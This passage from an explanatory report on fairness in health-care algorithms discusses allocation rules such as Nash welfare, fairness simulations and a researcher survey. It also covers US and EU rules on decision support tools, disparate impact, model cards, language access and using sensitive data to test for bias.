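$$\max_{b} \; \prod_g V_g(b_g).$$

Nash welfare multiplies the groups' outcomes together, so a low outcome for any group pulls the product down. Maximising that product protects groups that are doing badly but still gives weight to large gains elsewhere. In one of the paper's examples, two groups share two units of help. Maximising the total gives them outcomes of 1 and 12, maximin (which maximises the worst-off group's outcome) gives 5 and 4, and Nash welfare gives 3 and 8.

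The Nash rule is sensitive to group size. In the 100-call example it gives every call to group B, partly because one call changes the average of a small group more. Killian and colleagues regard this as a bias towards small groups. They correct it by duplicating members of the smaller groups until all groups are the same size, then scaling the results back. The corrected rule compares how much a call improves a person's chances relative to where they started. A call raises the chances of someone in group A from 60% to 70%, an improvement of about 17%, and of someone in group B from 40% to 46%, an improvement of 15%. The corrected rule therefore gives every call to group A, so a technical decision that few members would hear about can reverse who gets help.

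In computer simulations, fairer rules often reduced the total benefit only slightly. Killian and colleagues measured inequality between groups with the Gini index, which is 0 when every group has the same average outcome and 1 when inequality is greatest. In a simulation of mothers in a phone programme, their rules made outcomes two to four times as equal and reduced the total benefit by at most 15%. In a simulated diabetes programme, they found rules that made outcomes three times as equal while keeping 90% of the largest possible gain. When the goal was only to control blood sugar, the total benefit was almost the same as without a fairness rule.

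These ratios can exaggerate the improvement, since shrinking a small gap to a third of its size may make no noticeable difference. The groups in the diabetes simulation were defined by age and sex, not race or language. The simulations also assumed that each person's response to help was already known, which is what an insurer knows least about when a group is small.

### What public-health researchers would choose

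Altamirano, Portegies and Ghebreab (2026), in *From Awareness to Action*, surveyed 73 researchers in the Netherlands who work with machine learning and public health. One question described an app that sends fewer personalised lifestyle recommendations to poorer neighbourhoods than to richer ones. Participants ranked five possible responses, with 1 as the most important.

| Response | Average rank |
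|---|---|
| Ensure that recommendations are not worse for any income group | 2.12 |
| Give all income groups equal recommendations | 2.74 |
| Give similar recommendations to people with similar health needs | 2.94 |
| Put the most urgent needs first, even if the distribution is unequal | 3.21 |
| Update the recommendations regularly to improve fairness | 4.08 |

The most popular response is ambiguous. "Not worse" could mean no worse than what other income groups receive, which is close to equal treatment, or no worse than what the same group received before, which is closer to fair use. An app could meet the second standard by improving its advice for rich neighbourhoods and leaving its advice for poor ones unchanged. The survey also labelled this response "equity" and the next one "equality", which may have influenced the ranking.

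Most of the researchers would give up some accuracy for equal access. Of the 72 who answered, 45 would accept a small loss, 16 a moderate loss and 4 a significant one, while 7 would accept none. But they seem to do little about fairness in practice. When asked about a project of their own, 59 of the 73 reported little or no continuing effort to monitor fairness or train people to recognise bias. Only 8 of 72 said they would correct the app's bias immediately, while 53 would suggest further research or propose future improvements.

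These answers come from a small group of volunteers, so they do not represent the whole field, let alone people in poorer neighbourhoods. The question also leaves out the hardest problem, choosing who loses out, because an app can send more recommendations to poor neighbourhoods without sending fewer to rich ones. The researchers might have ranked the responses differently if the app had been allocating a limited number of calls from nurses.

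### Finding out what a call is worth

Choosing between the rules in the 100-call example requires knowing that a call adds 10 points in group A and 6 in group B. Small groups rarely provide enough data to measure this. If the insurer called a random half of group B and compared them with the other half, it might well measure a gain of 6 points, but the margin of error would be about 19 points. For group A, it would be about 13 points. The insurer could not tell which group benefited more, or even whether the calls helped.

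Until the insurer has better evidence, calling the same share of each group is a sensible starting point, because it avoids leaving a group out over a difference that may be due to chance. The insurer should also assign some calls by lottery, so that it keeps learning about people its program would otherwise ignore. If it called 60 randomly chosen Spanish speakers a month, after a year it could estimate the effect of a call on this group to within about 4 points.

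A small effect should not automatically lower a group's priority, because the problem may be how the call is made. If the nurse speaks only English, a call may do little for Elena. Suppose group B consists of Spanish speakers, and hiring a Spanish-speaking nurse raises the gain there from 6 points to 10. Every way of dividing the 100 calls would then produce 10 extra screenings, so the insurer could make all the calls to the worse-off group without reducing the total.

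## What the law requires and forbids

An insurer faces little legal risk when it hires a Spanish-speaking nurse. It faces more risk if it gives members extra calls because they are Hispanic, and it may face some if its program leaves them out. In 2026, the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) stopped treating unequal results as discrimination under one major civil rights law. It also decided that software developers no longer need to disclose whether their prediction tools use race, but it still requires hospitals and insurers to find out whether the tools do.

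### Two kinds of complaint

Treating people differently by race means using their race to decide what they get. Disparate impact is a legal theory under which a neutral practice can be unlawful because it harms one group more than others, even if there is, as National Law Review puts it, no apparent intent to discriminate.

Tailored advice can lead to complaints about different treatment or about unequal effects. If Elena Yoder's app sends her a message about family because her record says "Hispanic", she could object to the different treatment. If the app ignores ethnicity and ranks members by how often they answered past English-only reminders, Spanish speakers could object to the effect. Trying to avoid one complaint can also lead to the other. For example, if an insurer found too few Hispanic members on its call list and added points to their scores, members of other groups could complain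 that it treated them differently because of ethnicity.

Disparate impact cases usually have three steps. The person complaining shows that a practice harms one group more than others. The organisation then shows that it has a legitimate need for the practice. The person complaining can still win by showing that another practice would meet the need with less harm. A case against the cost-predicting program that Obermeyer and colleagues studied would have been strong. The hospital could have argued that it needed to find expensive patients, but predicting chronic conditions instead would have met that need nearly as well, with less harm to Black patients.

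The two most important federal laws here are Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 and Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act. Title VI bans discrimination by race, colour or national origin in programmes that receive federal money, including most hospitals. Section 1557 applies that ban to health programmes and adds sex, age and disability.

Courts hold recipients of federal money to the constitutional standard for classifying people by race, which allows it only for a compelling reason and only as far as necessary. The Supreme Court applied that standard in 2023 when it ruled against Harvard's use of race in admissions. The law is much less settled on how the standard applies to a risk formula that uses race to make a patient's estimate more accurate.

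### The rule on decision support tools

In 2024, HHS issued a rule under Section 1557, *Nondiscrimination in the use of patient care decision support tools* (45 CFR 92.210), that gives covered organisations three duties. They must not discriminate through such tools. They must make reasonable efforts to identify which of the tools they use have inputs measuring race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability. For each of those tools, they must make reasonable efforts to reduce the risk of discrimination. The second and third duties took effect in May 2025.

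The rule applies to organisations that receive HHS money for health programmes, HHS's own programmes, and the insurance marketplaces set up under the Affordable Care Act. Elena's insurer must follow it if, for example, it sells Medicare plans. The rule applies to the company that wrote the insurer's software only if that company receives such money itself.

This does not ban the use of race in medical formulas. A hospital that still used the old kidney multiplier would have to identify it and do something about it, most obviously by switching to the new equation. A hospital that used race to estimate Anita Rao's diabetes risk could probably keep doing so if it had good evidence that this made the estimates more accurate and had checked the results for each group.

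The text does not define "reasonable efforts". When HHS issued the rule, it said it would consider the organisation's size and resources, whether it used the tool as the developer intended, what the developer had disclosed about possible discrimination, and whether the organisation had a process for evaluating tools. A small clinic can therefore comply by doing less than a large insurer.

The duty to identify tools has a large gap, because it covers only those with inputs that *measure* race or another listed trait. The cost-predicting program, the best-documented case of racial bias in a health algorithm, did not use race, so a hospital could have left it off its list. The text also does not mention proxies, so an insurer could argue that an area deprivation score measures poverty, and that a preference for Spanish measures language rather than national origin. The general ban on discrimination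 still applies to all these tools, but a complaint about them would probably have to rely on disparate impact.

### Messages, call lists and chatbots

HHS defines a patient care decision support tool as one that a covered organisation uses to support clinical decision-making. This definition fits some parts of Elena's app better than others. The table gives the most likely reading, assuming her insurer is covered.

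| Tool | Within the rule? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Risk model that suggests a blood-sugar test | Yes | It affects what care she is offered |
| Ranking of members for nurse calls | Probably | It decides who gets help with their care |
| Choice between a plain reminder and one about family | Doubtful | The recommended test is the same |
| Insurer's chatbot, when asked whether to see a doctor | Probably | It gives a patient advice about care |
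| The same chatbot on a technology company's website | Usually not | The company is unlikely to be a covered organisation |

A message programme that falls outside the definition is still part of the insurer's health programme, so the general ban on discrimination applies to it. Elena could complain about a reminder that stereotyped her, though she might struggle to show that it denied her anything.

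The last two rows may describe the same model giving the same bad answer. This rule protects Elena only if she opened the chatbot through her insurer rather than finding it herself. People who use a public chatbot in place of a doctor may need protection most.

### Is the rule still in force?

A federal court has struck down the provisions of the 2024 rule that extended the definition of sex discrimination to include gender identity, according to IFEBP's *HHS Vacates Certain Provisions of the 2024 Nondiscrimination in Health Programs* (2026). The ruling does not affect the section on decision support tools, and HHS stated in the heading of its June 2026 announcement that core protections remain in effect. In November 2026, Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) described the nondiscrimination rule as the only federal minimum standard left for many decision support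 tools, because they fall outside the Food and Drug Administration's review of medical devices.

### The end of disparate impact under Title VI

On 23 July 2026, HHS announced that it was removing disparate impact from its Title VI regulations, effective immediately. It argued mainly that the old provisions went beyond the law itself, which it reads as banning only intentional discrimination, and that they encouraged organisations to balance their results by race to avoid investigation. The head of its civil rights office said HHS would not pressure doctors and hospitals "to sort people by race to satisfy a statistic". The Justice Department had changed its own Title VI regulations in December 2025, following an executive order by President Trump against disparate-impact liability.

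LeadingAge's *HHS Eliminates Disparate Impact Provisions from Title VI Regulations* reports that HHS made the change without first inviting public comment, and lists three of the provisions it removed:

- a ban on methods that have the effect of discriminating by race, colour or national origin
- a duty to take affirmative action to overcome the effects of an organisation's own past discrimination
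- permission to give special consideration to race, colour or national origin to reach groups that a programme was not serving adequately

The third deletion matters most for outreach. A federally funded clinic that aimed vaccine adverts at mostly Black or Latino ZIP codes could once have cited the deleted permission. Its removal does not make every such campaign illegal, but the clinic would be safer choosing areas by death rates or vaccination rates alone. For the same reason, the insurer would be safer giving priority to members who are long overdue for a test than to members of one ethnic group.

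Critics had already objected to the Justice Department's version, and the National Health Law Program (NHeLP), an advocacy group, warned that HHS would follow. NHeLP argues that disparate impact rules let communities challenge reduced access to care and harmful delays in treatment without having to prove intent. Intent is especially hard to prove with algorithms, because developers can build a biased one without meaning to harm anyone. HHS's worry about racial balancing has some basis, because adding points for race is a quick way to even out a result. But replacing a badly chosen prediction target, as the developers of the cost-predicting program did, involves no racial balancing.

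The practical loss is smaller than it may seem, because patients have been unable to bring these cases themselves since 2001, when the Supreme Court ruled in *Alexander v. Sandoval* that private individuals cannot sue over disparate impact under Title VI. That ruling left enforcement to federal agencies. LeadingAge concludes that people with such claims are now "effectively without recourse under Title VI".

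Intentional discrimination remains illegal, and patients can still sue over it. HHS says it will consider statistical disparities, along with other evidence, when deciding whether discrimination was intentional. An audit showing that a program passes over Black patients could therefore count against a hospital, especially if the hospital hid the results. But courts generally want evidence that someone acted at least partly *because of* the effect on a group, and knowing about the effect is not enough by itself.

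The status of disparate impact under Section 1557 is less clear. LeadingAge points out that HHS changed only its Title VI regulations. However, the Section 1557 rule refers to those regulations for its specific prohibitions on racial discrimination, so deleting their effects test may have weakened the Section 1557 rule. Hospitals must still identify tools that use race and reduce the risk of discrimination, but they can now argue that a neutral tool with unequal results does not discriminate.

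### What software developers had to disclose

A hospital can identify tools that use race much more easily if the developers disclose it. Since January 2025, developers of federally certified health record software have had to disclose this for the prediction tools they supply with it, such as a score for the risk of readmission. California Attorney General (2026) describes the requirement as a response to the spread of automated tools trained on health records. Developers have had to make 31 facts about each tool available to users, in what the field calls a "model card". These facts include who built and funded the tool, what data it was trained on, how well it performs and how the developer will monitor it.

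Developers had to declare whether a tool's inputs included race, ethnicity, language, sex, sexual orientation, gender identity, date of birth, data on social circumstances or assessments of health status. They also had to describe how well the training data represented different groups and what they had done to reduce bias. A hospital could use these disclosures to find a race correction, or to notice that a model was trained on very few Hispanic patients. The requirement did not cover tools that a hospital bought separately, or an insurer's own app like Elena's.

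In December 2025, ONC, the office that runs the certification programme, proposed removing the requirement. The proposal would have cut 34 of the programme's 60 criteria and revised seven, according to Covington's *HHS Proposes Changes to the Health IT Certification Program and Information Blocking* (2026). ONC released the final rule, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), on 26 October 2026. It cuts only 14 criteria, but Pennic (2026) reports in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* that it completely removes the model cards for prediction tools and the duty to manage those tools' risks. Both requirements end on 28 December 2026.

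According to Nonalgorithmic, ONC argued that clinicians rarely opened the model cards, that the cost of compliance discouraged investment, and that algorithm safety was a matter for the Food and Drug Administration and the nondiscrimination rule. A large majority of public comments opposed the removal. Some commenters replied that model cards were mainly for the people who buy and oversee software, so whether doctors read them during appointments was irrelevant. This is a good reply, particularly because the nondiscrimination rule still requires hospitals to find out which tools use race. From the end of December, a hospital that wants this information will have to ask for it in its contract, and a small clinic may not have the bargaining power to get it.

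A model card can't replace checking what a tool does in use, though. Nonalgorithmic compares the change with a Medicare pilot in which AI helps decide whether to approve treatments. In Texas, the AI approved 62% of requests, and the approval rate rose to 84% after clinician review. These figures became public because a digital rights group sued for the records, and no model card would have contained them. To find bias, a hospital needs the same kind of record for each racial and language group.

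### Language help

Health organisations covered by Section 1557 must take reasonable steps to give people with limited English meaningful access to their services. Language help must be free, accurate and timely. Organisations must also tell people that this help is available, in at least the 15 languages most often spoken by people with limited English in their state.

These duties depend on how well a person knows English, not on which language they prefer. Elena grew up speaking Spanish, but if she is fluent in English, her insurer probably has no legal duty to write to her in Spanish. Doing so would still be sensible if she asked.

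The 2024 rule also covers machine translation. A qualified human translator must review the machine's version if the text is critical to someone's rights or care, or if accuracy is essential. An insurer can do this for a standard reminder, which it translates once and sends to thousands of people. The requirement is hard to apply to a chatbot that writes each answer in Spanish while the patient waits. The insurer could argue that the chatbot isn't translating, because there is no English text. But a Spanish speaker who is told the wrong dose is in the same danger whether or not the answer was translated, and the general duty to provide accurate help should still apply.

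Support for these duties has weakened elsewhere in the government. In March 2025, President Trump made English the country's official language and revoked an order from 2000 on access for people with limited English. The Justice Department later withdrew its guidance on the subject. Neither step repealed the Section 1557 rule.

The July 2026 change, which deleted the effects test from HHS's Title VI regulations, may prove more important. The Supreme Court relied largely on that test in 1974, when it treated a failure to provide language help to Chinese-speaking pupils in San Francisco as discrimination by national origin. The Section 1557 duty still binds insurers because it is written out separately and does not require proof of unequal effects. But an opponent could argue in court that this duty goes further than the law allows.

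### Testing for bias in the European Union

American insurers may generally record members' ethnicity, or guess it from their surnames, to look for unequal treatment. In the EU, data protection law treats ethnic origin as sensitive and forbids developers from using it unless an exception applies, such as the person's explicit consent. The EU's highest court ruled in 2022 that data can also count as sensitive if they reveal such information indirectly, so guessing ethnicity from a surname would probably need an exception too.

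Because testing for bias requires sensitive data, such as people's ethnicity, the EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, included an exception that allowed developers of high-risk systems to use them for this purpose. Developers had to show that other data, including artificial or anonymised data, would not be good enough. They also had to restrict access to the sensitive data and delete them after correcting the bias.

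The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the AI Act with effect from 27 July 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). A new Article 4a lets developers of high-risk systems use sensitive data "to the extent strictly necessary" to detect and correct bias, with safeguards for people's rights. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) describes this as an extension of the previous legal basis. While lawmakers were considering the change, the EU's data protection authorities recommended keeping the strict necessity test and clearly limiting when developers could rely on the provision, National Law Review reports.

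The exception covers only testing and correction. A developer could use ethnicity to check whether a diabetes model misses more cases among South Asian patients, but would need another legal basis, probably consent, to choose messages according to patients' ethnicity. European law still bans indirect discrimination by ethnic origin in health care, its equivalent of disparate impact. So a European hospital may find it harder than an American one to get the data that would reveal a biased algorithm, but a European patient harmed by such an algorithm has clearer grounds for a legal complaint than an American patient.

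The EU has also delayed the main duties for high-risk AI. *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, published by Slovenia's communications regulator, AKOS, gives the new dates. The duties will apply from 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists separately, including pricing health insurance and sorting emergency patients by urgency, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices. Under strict conditions, developers of medical AI can already use ethnic data to test for bias, but the AI Act will not require most of them to look for it until 2028.
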